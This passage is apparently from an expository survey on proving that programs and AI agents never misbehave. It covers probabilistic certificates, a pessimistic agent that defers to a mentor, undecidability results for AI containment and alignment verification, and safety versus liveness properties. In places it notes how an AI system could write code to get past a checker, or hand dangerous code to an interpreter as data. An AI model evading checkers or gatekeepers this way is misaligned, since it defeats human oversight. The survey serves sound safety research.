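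A finite program can also have an ordinary certificate if it can become permanently safe. Suppose each night the backup program has a 1% chance of deleting the only good copy and a 3% chance of permanently losing its permission to delete files. Let V be 1 after a deletion, 0 after the loss of permission, and 1/4 until one of these happens. While V is 1/4, its expected value after the next night is 0.01 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.96 × 1/4 = 1/4, so the chance of ever deleting the copy is at most 1/4.

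### Proof rules for probabilistic programs

Whenever the chance of misbehaving is below one, there is a certificate that proves it. One such certificate is the function V(s), the chance of eventual misbehaviour from state s. It is never negative, equals 1 once the program has misbehaved, and before that equals its expected value after the next step.

*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) turns this idea into a formal rule for proving claims about programs. The paper studies termination, meaning arrival at a chosen final state, but the mathematics is the same if that state represents misbehaviour. Its programs make random choices and may also leave some decisions to an opponent. V must not rise whichever option the opponent picks.

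They prove that the rule is *sound*, so it never proves a false limit, and *relatively complete*, so it can prove every true limit if one can prove the arithmetic statements that come up along the way. Completeness requires that V can be written in the language of arithmetic, not just that it exists. They show that this is always possible, because a computer can calculate the chance of reaching the final state within m steps, and this chance approaches V as m grows. However, they note that no algorithm can find a certificate in every case.

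Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also give a sound and relatively complete rule for proving that a program almost surely reaches its final state, a problem they describe as 40 years old. The backup program with even odds illustrates the rule. Its expected number of copies stays the same from night to night, so by Ville's inequality, a program with ten copies has at most a 10/H chance of ever reaching H copies. If it never reaches H, it moves among finitely many states and almost surely loses everything. The chance of losing everything is therefore at least 1 − 10/H for every H, so it is one.

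Some programs fall between these two cases, reaching the final state with a probability of, for example, at least 50%. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić, 2016) introduced a tool for them called a *stochastic invariant*, which is a set of states together with an upper limit p on the probability that the program ever leaves the set. In 2022, Chatterjee, Žikelić and two colleagues proposed the rule that if a program almost surely either finishes or leaves the set, it finishes with probability at least 1 − p. They claimed that this rule was also complete.

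Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana found a counterexample, a program that finishes with probability 1/2 although it can always finish within two steps. The two-urn program causes the same difficulty if drawing two black balls counts as finishing. For some k, the set must leave out a state that the program reaches if it is still running after k steps, since otherwise half of the runs would stay in the set without ever finishing. The chance of still running after k steps is 1/2 + 1/(2(k + 1)), which is always more than 1/2, so one can prove any bound below 1/2 by choosing a large enough k, but not 1/2 itself. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana repair the rule by requiring a series of sets, with limits p + 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

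Computers can find some certificates automatically. *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (Žikelić, 2023) presents methods for programs that may run for ever. It also describes how to train neural networks to control physical systems with guarantees of this kind. One network produces a candidate function, and a separate procedure checks it. In a test with an inverted pendulum, the first candidate violated the condition on expected values, and the second passed the check.

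Certificates can also prove more complicated requirements than never reaching a bad state. Abate and Ichtchenko cover requirements such as "if A happens infinitely often, so does B" for programs with countably infinite state spaces. Their method can prove any such requirement that holds almost surely. If a requirement holds with a lower probability, the method can prove a bound as close to that probability as desired.

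### An agent that plans for the worst

All these methods require somebody to describe the program and the bad states. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply Ville's inequality to a learning agent whose designers cannot list every bad outcome. With a third researcher, they also proved that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything, and their pessimistic agent gives up that kind of optimality.

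The agent considers a countable collection of *world-models*. Each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. A higher β adds more models and makes the agent more cautious.

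Since such an agent has little reason to try anything new, it also has a mentor, who may be a human or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behavior from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward of the agent's own best plan by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

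Cohen and Hutter assume that the collection contains every world-model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and that the true environment is one of these. Let E be an event the designers would want to avoid, such as deleting the only good copy. A computer must be able to detect E, within related limits, from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, but the designers need not be able to describe it.

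Under these assumptions, the collection also contains a model that matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Call this the *doomed model*, and let w be its prior probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never chooses an action that makes E happen for the first time, where

δ = (1 − β)/w.

In the proof, the agent has to include the doomed model in its selection while that model's probability is above 1 − β, because the other models together have a probability below β. In the doomed model, any plan that begins by causing E earns nothing, so the agent chooses a plan with a better worst case, or calls on the mentor if no plan has one.

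The agent can therefore cause E only if misleading observations push the probability of the doomed model down to 1 − β. Until E happens, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. Cohen and Hutter then use the fact that the expected value of one divided by the true model's probability stays constant.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but an agent thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times out of four. The agent gives the true model a probability of 1/2, and one divided by that is 2. Heads would lower the probability to 2/5, and tails would raise it to 2/3. One divided by these probabilities is 5/2 and 3/2, whose average is again 2.

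Therefore, (1 − β) divided by the current probability of the doomed model works as a certificate until E happens. It is never negative, it reaches 1 when that probability falls to 1 − β, and its expected value does not rise. It starts at δ, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the agent ever drops the doomed model from its selection is at most δ.

### Deferring to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent calls on the mentor almost surely tends to zero. Suppose the mentor kept looking better than the agent's own plan by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, and would see the results of the mentor's way of acting. The models in its selection would come to give the same predictions of those results, so copying the mentor would no longer have a bad worst case. But the agent's own plan always has at least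 as good a worst case, so the margin would disappear. By this reasoning, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and has less and less reason to call.

They also show that one of the agent's reasons for deferring, that every plan looks worthless, almost surely stops arising eventually. They assume that true rewards never fall below some positive number. The agent's estimates approach the true values, so from some point on at least one plan has a worst case above zero.

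The other deferrals become rarer, but Cohen and Hutter do not prove that they end. If the chance of deferring at step n were 1/n, the sum of the chances would be infinite and the agent would almost surely keep calling on the mentor for ever. The guarantee does not cover the mentor's actions, so a mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each call would almost surely cause one if the calls never ended. If the mentor would never cause the event, the chance that it ever happens is at most δ.

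Even a careful mentor may not be safe when working with the agent. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. An observer watches for signs that the choices favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a bias. With the pessimistic agent involved, the observer almost surely becomes that certain, however high β is, because the agent learns to choose heads more often. The guarantee still holds, so when β is close to one, the toss that takes the observer past 99% must usually be the mentor's. The agent can thus bring an event close to happening, and the mentor can then trigger it.

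### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

If the doomed model has a prior probability of one in a million, a δ of 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for the worst case over models that cover all but a hundred-millionth of its beliefs. The designers can help by letting the mentor choose the first actions, which makes the true model and the doomed model more probable before the agent takes over. But they can't calculate the β they need without knowing the prior probability of a model that involves an event they may never have thought of.

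The agent also needs far too much computing power unless its collection of models is very simple. A simple collection is less likely to contain the true environment, and the proof fails if the true environment is missing, because a false model's probability can fall to zero. Cohen and Hutter hope for practical approximations. They give no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

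The guarantee applies only to events that have never happened. If the mentor deletes the only good copy once, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing the same later. The guarantee also does not cover faults in the agent's hardware, since the theory assumes that the agent always calculates correctly. A machine of fixed size with constant noise would almost surely miscalculate at some point.

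Some assumption about what the agent can learn is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general a learner that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Under this assumption, their algorithm avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does, and the rate at which it asks for help tends to zero as the length of the run grows.

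This is not yet a guarantee for an endless run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model and explains that the total shortfall compared with the mentor tends to zero as the planned run gets longer, but generally grows from step to step within any one run.

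## The view that this is a question of logic, which no general method can answer

A program that uses no randomness and gets all its input at the start has only one possible run. Its code and input determine whether it ever misbehaves. On this view, there is a fact to find out rather than a probability to calculate, and the difficulty is that no algorithm can find it out for every program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that is easy to adapt to the backup program. Suppose the program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and deletes the only good copy if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program eventually misbehaves if and only if the conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, and nobody has found a counterexample below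 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for a million steps, and it did not misbehave. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, misbehaved at step 1,001.

### From halting to misbehaving

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such an algorithm, D, existed. Then one could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. If D's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if the answer is no, G halts. When given its own code, G therefore halts exactly when D's answer is that it does not, which contradicts the assumption that D is always right.

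The same limit applies to misbehaviour. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on I, in isolation, so that T cannot touch the files.
2. Delete the only good copy.

The new program misbehaves exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program ever deletes the copy would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

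### Waiting for something that never happens

If a program eventually misbehaves, anyone can find out by running it for long enough. But waiting never proves that a program is safe, because one that has behaved well for a billion steps may still misbehave at the next.

It is sometimes possible to show that a program is safe without running it forever. The program may contain no instruction to delete anything, or it may return to an earlier state and so repeat the same steps endlessly. But no method can find evidence of safety for every safe program. If one could, we could run a program while searching for evidence that it is safe. Eventually either the program would misbehave or the search would succeed, so the question would be decidable, which it is not.

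Pérez-Acle proves this for any "rulebook" that supports each approval with evidence a computer can check in a finite time. He also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve the program itself, and deletes the copy if it finds any. (Programs can refer to their own code, by a standard theorem.) If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, the search cannot succeed, because the rulebook would then have approved a program that deletes the copy. The program therefore searches forever and deletes nothing. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its rulebook's code.

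This asymmetry applies to requirements such as "never delete the copy". If the requirement is to answer every request eventually, no general method can confirm either compliance or violation. A program may fail to answer the next request after answering a million, and it may still answer a request that has waited a million steps.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice generalised the halting result to properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. He proved that if some programs compute functions with a certain property and others do not, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its function has that property. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states this for sets of programs. If, for each function, a set contains either all or none of the programs that compute it, the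 set is decidable only if it is empty or contains every program.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program with no output on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.) Choose a program Q that has the property. For any program T and input I, write a new program that runs T on I and then runs Q on the input the new program was given. If T halts on I, the new program computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If T runs for ever, the new program never gives an output, so it lacks the property. Recognising the property in every case would therefore solve the halting problem.

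The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, or of the running time. Strictly, it does not cover what a program does while running either, since two programs can give the same outputs even if only one of them deletes a file first. The two-step program above deals with deletion directly, and Pérez-Acle extends the theorem to rules about any visible actions. If such a rule permits some programs and forbids others, no method can confirm every program that the rule classifies the same way as one that never does anything visible, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may be about to act.

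*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how to defeat any given procedure for checking proposed changes to a program. It constructs a change that is good if the procedure rejects it and bad if the procedure accepts it. Rice's theorem does not by itself supply such a counterexample. The paper also proves that no method can always find an improvement, even though finding one improvement looks easier than judging every proposal.

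### Programs that use chance

Random choices make the question even harder. Logicians rank questions in the *arithmetical hierarchy* by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in front of a condition a computer can check.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an n such that … | the program misbehaves at some step n |
| Π1 | for every n, … | the program has not misbehaved by any step n |
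| Σ2 | there is an m such that, for every n, … | some input m keeps the program running beyond every step n |
| Π2 | for every m there is an n such that … | on every input m, the program halts at some step n |

A question is *complete* for its level if a method for answering it would also answer every other question at that level.

Suppose the backup program tosses coins. A computer can calculate P(τ ≤ n) for any n by going through all possible tosses in the first n steps. "The chance of ever misbehaving is more than 1%" is therefore a Σ1 statement, and if it is true, calculating P(τ ≤ n) for larger and larger n will eventually confirm it. "The chance of ever misbehaving is one" is a Π2 statement. It means that for every m there is an n such that P(τ ≤ n) is greater than 1 − 1/m, which can be true even if P(τ ≤ n) stays below one for every n.

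Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove that this question is Π2-complete. They write about programs that halt, but the proof is the same if a program misbehaves where theirs would halt. They start from a question already known to be Π2-complete, which is whether an ordinary program Q halts on every input. Number the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write a random program as follows:

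1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let i be the number of tails.
2. Run Q, in isolation, on input i.
3. Delete the only good copy.

Q receives input i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. If Q halts on every input, the random program deletes the copy with probability 1. If Q runs forever on input 5, for example, the random program has at least a 1/64 chance of never deleting the copy. So the random program deletes the copy with probability 1 if and only if Q halts on every input.

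No general method can therefore confirm every case in which a probabilistic program almost surely misbehaves, although waiting is enough to confirm that an ordinary program misbehaves. Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not confirm every such case. It could confirm every case in which the average wait for misbehaviour is finite, because Kaminski and Katoen also show that whether this wait is finite is a Σ2-complete question.

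### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to AI. They treat a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and misbehaves if running it harms humans. They call the program containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume the superintelligence can simulate any other program and perform at least one harmful operation. Their proof uses the two-step program above, with harming humans in place of deleting the copy, and they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

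The paper's title claims more than its theorem proves. The theorem rules out a strategy that is right about every program and also lets every harmless one run. A strategy that runs nothing is safe but useless, and one that runs only programs it can prove harmless may be both safe and useful. Alfonseca and colleagues say the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but a checker can also avoid errors by sometimes giving no answer.

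They admit that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to current agents, which combine a language model with software tools. An agent misbehaves if it ever asks a computer to run a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. Limiting the agent to approved tools does not remove the difficulty if one of them is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

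### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that somebody has written a judge function, which approves or rejects each output given the input. A system misbehaves if the judge rejects its output for at least one input. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system misbehaves. However, they propose building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, using only combinations that preserve the proof. This would give infinitely many systems with a guarantee of safety.

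Their main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always halts, however many layers engineers add. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. It takes much less computation to run the judge on each output before releasing it, and to replace any output it rejects with one it approves. The system then never gives a rejected output, and nobody has to predict what the network will do. However, the replacements may be useless, and somebody still has to write a good judge.

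A network that always halts may become part of a system that does not, for example if an agent keeps calling it in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

Even if a program always halts, whether its behavior can be fully checked also depends on the range of inputs. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and checks whether it is the sum of two primes always halts, but determining whether it ever answers "no" would require settling Goldbach's conjecture. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive test works because their inputs have a fixed length. They also point out that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

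### Programs that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a proof that a program is safe can still hold after the program modifies itself. He defines a program as misbehaving if the function it computes is outside a chosen set of acceptable functions. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version.

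He assumes that the rule treats programs alike if they compute the same function, that it turns at least one acceptable program into an unacceptable one, and that a program with no output, which he counts as unacceptable, stays unacceptable under the rule. He then asks whether the rule preserves a given program's status, so that the program is either acceptable both before and after the change or unacceptable both times. The answer depends only on the function the program computes, and it is yes for some programs and no for others. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

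From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. He adds that a system can be certified permanently only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem is correct, but neither conclusion follows from it. In his example, a program is acceptable if it gives an output for every input, and the change makes a program give no output for any input except zero. The change therefore makes every acceptable program unacceptable. We can predict this without an algorithm, but it is hard to tell whether a program was acceptable before the change.

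Other rules do make the next version impossible to predict in general. Suppose the current version is harmless, but the next will run some stored program T and delete the only good copy if T halts. A general method for predicting whether the next version is safe would then solve the halting problem. But a program can also keep changing and remain provably safe. If version n only prints the number n, each version behaves differently but none deletes anything. The gate that Scrivens describes, which accepts only changes it can prove safe, applies the same idea to more useful programs.

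Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that one can check any fixed finite system, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and that a self-modifying program might turn into any of them. This objection is good if nothing limits the changes. If the engineers allow only changes that preserve a safety proof, they don't need to certify systems the program will never become. He says that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

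### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a method of verifying alignment can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A system counts as aligned if its behaviour over all possible inputs scores high enough, and as misaligned otherwise. A method is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system, *complete* if it passes every aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

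A sound and complete method gives the right answer for every system. Rice's theorem rules out such a method for systems that can carry out any computation. One can exist for ordinary neural networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so no such method is tractable unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Agarwal groups current language models with ordinary neural networks because the models' context windows and numerical precision are finite.

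Agarwal gives a separate argument that a sound and tractable method must be incomplete, because it can try only a limited number of inputs. Suppose a system takes inputs from 0 to 1, and outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 otherwise. It is aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. A method that tries no input in that range must classify both systems the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

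This argument assumes that the method can only try inputs. A method that can also read the system's parameters can look up the threshold. But the trilemma doesn't depend on this argument, because the difficulty of giving a right answer for every system already rules out having all three qualities.

In an experiment with a small neural network, a fast and sound method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. It was inconclusive for the larger areas Agarwal tried, which started at 64%. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three qualities it gives up. Completeness is the least harmful one to give up when trying to be sure about one particular program, because a sound method never certifies an unsafe program.

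### What follows for a particular program

A question can be undecidable only when it is asked about infinitely many programs. For a single program with a fixed input, the answer to "does it ever misbehave?" is either yes or no, so either the trivial algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and a proof can settle that. Franco and Gershenson accept that the safety of a single agent is a single proposition that somebody might prove. Similarly, the program with one urn misbehaves almost surely and the program with two urns does not, although no method can answer such questions for all random programs.

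The lack of a general method also does not mean that a program will misbehave. For example, Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own approval never finds it and never deletes anything.

He also measured how often ordinary testing fails on random programs. He generated 2.2 million of them, between 4 and 24 instructions long, and about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30% of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that programs which defeat a checker are rare unless somebody designs them that way, though he warns that random instructions are not a sample of real software.

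But the programs that matter most may not resemble random ones. An AI system could write code to get past a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole world.

But a gatekeeper does not have to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that it can work if some checkable list includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Operating systems already use such a checker, eBPF, which admits additions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe. A sound checker refuses any program written to confuse it, along with some safe ones. A gatekeeper can also let a program run and block the command to delete the copy if it comes. This requires no prediction, but it works only for misbehaviour that a monitor can recognise in time.

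### Finite machines

On a real computer, the question is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it uses no randomness and receives no further input, then within 2ᵐ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat from there forever. Running it for that long shows whether it ever misbehaves.

This is rarely practical. Even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson study agents whose context, the record of inputs and results that they work from, has a fixed size. They show that checking such an agent can be *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A checker that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every context the agent could reach. If the context holds ten digits,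 that is 10,000,000,009 contexts, counting the shorter ones at the start of the run.

If a program may run for at most T steps, running it answers the question, but a checker that is always right must sometimes take roughly T steps too. Suppose the program begins by running the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing otherwise. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong, so a checker that always takes far fewer than T steps must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with eight time limits. The one that ran the program for the full time was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

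## What counts as undesired behaviour, and what "eventually" means

Someone has to choose which runs count as undesired before even a perfect checker can be used. The same program can misbehave with probability zero, one or something in between, depending on that choice.

### Five readings of "eventually"

The program with one urn misbehaves whenever it draws a black ball. Suppose it keeps drawing afterwards. The chance of a black ball at step n is 1/(n + 1), and the draws are independent because the program adds a white ball whatever it draws. One can ask five questions about this program.

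1. Does it misbehave at least once? Almost surely yes, because the risks have an infinite sum.
2. Does it misbehave infinitely often? Almost surely yes. The chance of drawing only white balls from step m to step n is m/(m + 1) × (m + 1)/(m + 2) × ⋯ × n/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. So however long the program has run, another black ball almost surely follows.
3. Does it misbehave at every step from some point on? Almost surely no. Each risk is at most 1/2, so the chance of k black balls in a row from any given step is at most 1/2ᵏ.
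4. Does it misbehave in a positive share of steps? Almost surely no. On average it draws about 13 black balls in the first million steps and 20 in the first billion, so the share tends to zero.
5. How likely is it to misbehave at a given late step? At step 1,000,000, the chance is about one in a million.

Rainfall records would follow the same pattern if the climate never changed and each year were independent. The wettest of the first n + 1 years would be equally likely to be any of them, so the latest would set a record with probability 1/(n + 1). *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978) uses this argument for records of any kind. According to a result that Devroye (1988) uses to study random trees, the number of records in n years is typically about ln n, give or take about √(ln n). A million years would therefore bring about 14 records, give or take four. New records would keep occurring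 forever, at intervals that tend to become much longer.

The program with two urns, whose risk of misbehaving at step n is 1/(n + 1)², misbehaves at least once with probability 1/2. It almost surely misbehaves only finitely many times, and averages about 0.645 bad steps in an endless run.

| Reading | Notation | One urn | Two urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | F bad | 1 | 1/2 |
| Infinitely often | G F bad | 1 | 0 |
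| At every step from some point on | F G bad | 0 | 0 |
| In a positive share of steps | – | 0 | 0 |
| At step 1,000,000 | – | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻¹² |

The notation comes from temporal logic, a language for writing requirements on runs. F means "now or at some later step", and G means "now and at every later step". So G F bad means that infinitely many steps are bad, while F G bad means that from some step on, every step is bad. F and G cannot express a share of steps. The last row differs from the others because it gives the chance of misbehaving at one step, which is a number for that step and doesn't define a set of undesired runs.

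The relevant reading depends on the harm. The backup program deleting the only good copy matters even if it happens only once. If the program sometimes starts a few minutes late, the office probably cares only about the share of nights when this happens.

### When "infinitely often" is all or nothing

Let P(Aₙ) be the chance, as seen from the start, that the program misbehaves at step n. The two *Borel–Cantelli lemmas* are:

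1. If P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ⋯ is finite, the program almost surely misbehaves only finitely often.
2. If the sum is infinite and the steps are independent, the program almost surely misbehaves infinitely often.

Knill (2026) gives short proofs of both in *Unit 9* of his notes for a Harvard course. When the sum is finite, the chance of any misbehaviour from step m onwards is at most P(Aₘ) + P(Aₘ₊₁) + ⋯. This total tends to zero as m grows. A program that misbehaves infinitely often must misbehave after every m, so the chance of that is no larger than any of these totals and must be zero. When the sum is infinite and the events are independent, the chance of no misbehaviour from step m onwards is the product of the chances of getting through each step. As with the per-step risks, the infinite sum makes this product zero for every m, so the program almost surely misbehaves infinitely often.

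The lemma for finite sums also shows that the share of black balls tends to zero. By step 2ᵏ, the one-urn program has drawn at most k black balls on average, so for any ε > 0, the chance that their share exceeds ε is at most k/(ε2ᵏ). These chances have a finite sum over k, so the share almost surely exceeds ε at only finitely many of the steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. At any step in between, the share is at most twice the share at the next power of 2, so it eventually stays below 2ε.

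The lemma for infinite sums fails without independence. Suppose a program picks one random number X between 0 and 1 at the start and misbehaves at step n if X is less than 1/(n + 1). Its chance of misbehaving at each step, seen from the start, is the same as with one urn. But if X is 0.01, it misbehaves at the first 98 steps and never again, and if X is 1/2 or more, it never misbehaves. Its chance of ever misbehaving is 1/2, and its chance of misbehaving infinitely often is zero. The per-step risks hₙ show the difference because they are conditional. Here h₁ is 1/2 and all the others are zero.

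When the events Aₙ are dependent, the probability that infinitely many of them occur can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. *Probability II*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, gives the case where every Aₙ is the same event. For example, a backup program might toss a fair coin on the first day, then start late every night if it lands heads and on time every night otherwise. The program starts late infinitely often with probability 1/2.

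With independent steps, such an answer is impossible. *Kolmogorov's zero-one law* concerns *tail events*, which are events that no change to finitely many steps can affect. If the steps are independent, every tail event has probability zero or one. (This is a different result from the zero-one law of Hart and colleagues.)

To see why, let T be a tail event. The first n steps have no effect on T, so T is independent of them. This holds for every n, so T is independent of the whole run. But the whole run determines whether T happens, so T is independent of itself. Therefore P(T) = P(T and T) = P(T) × P(T), so P(T) is either zero or one.

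Misbehaving infinitely often is a tail event, because adding or removing a thousand black balls at the start can't change whether the total number of black balls is infinite. A single bad step at the start is enough for a program to misbehave at least once, so that is not a tail event. The two-urn program can therefore misbehave at least once with probability 1/2, even though its steps are independent.

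### Violations with and without a first moment

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement by whether a finite part of a run can prove a violation. A requirement is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could comply. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that complies.

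"Never delete the only good copy" and "serve requests in the order they arrive" are safety properties, while "halt at some point" and "answer every request eventually" are liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety violation has an "identifiable point" at which an observer can recognise it. A liveness violation has no such point, because the required event may still happen while the program is running.

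"Draw only finitely many black balls" is also a liveness property, since perfect behaviour could follow any finite beginning. The one-urn program violates it with probability one over an endless run, but has drawn only finitely many black balls by any step n, so the probability that a violation has occurred by step n is always zero. The limit of P(τ ≤ n) therefore gives the probability of misbehaving only if the undesired behaviour is the violation of a safety property.

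Many requirements combine both kinds, such as "finish a new copy at some point, and delete nothing before then". Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement P is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part allows exactly the runs whose finite beginnings can all be continued in a way that complies with P. The liveness part allows exactly the runs that comply with P or violate the safety part, so a run that meets both parts complies with P. This second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has an allowed continuation. If no continuation complies with P, then all of them violate the safety part and are therefore allowed.

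Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. One can prove a safety property by finding a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Proving a liveness property requires a measure of remaining work, such as the number of files still to copy, that keeps falling and can't fall for ever. A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since anyone with a clock can tell whether a program has failed to answer within two seconds.

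### The procrastination paradox

A program can violate a liveness property without ever making an irreversible mistake. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give an example in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation at the next step.

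The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

The argument depends on the agent trusting that whatever its later self proves is true. If both use the same formal system, that system has to prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable in the system, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can already prove the statement itself. A system that can prove it about every statement can therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify trusting its later self in this way, so it presses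 the button. It also can't use this kind of argument to justify obviously harmless changes to its own program.

One remedy is a series of systems in which each trusts only the one below it. An agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times, so it can't put off pressing the button forever. Fallenstein and Soares find another remedy more promising. It allows endless rewrites, but each system trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, this holds", where a computer can check the claim for each t. Their example is that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. This is a safety property, whereas "the button gets pressed at some time" does not have the required form.

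Discounting future rewards can bring a goal into that form. If the weights on future rewards have a finite sum, everything after a late enough step can make only a small, known difference, so the agent can compare plans using finite sums. But discounting also changes the goal. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggested discounting, but also asked whether a wonderful civilisation that dies after some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

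The post shows that replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. It imagines an endless line of agents who consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. Agent i must press a button if the chance that a later agent presses it is below one, and otherwise may do anything. Let bᵢ be the chance, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later agent presses. If bᵢ were below one, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would have to press, which would make bᵢ one. Every bᵢ must therefore be one, yet the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses.

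The difficulty is that the equations have more than one solution. So did the equation for the backup program that gains and loses copies. There, counting only drops within n nights, and then letting n grow, gave the right solution. The same method gives the right answer here if no agent presses, because the chance of a press within n steps is then zero for every n. In logical terms, a reader of the post said, the agents' argument links each agent to the next but has no base case. A last agent in the line would have nobody to rely on and would press the button.

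### The point of no return
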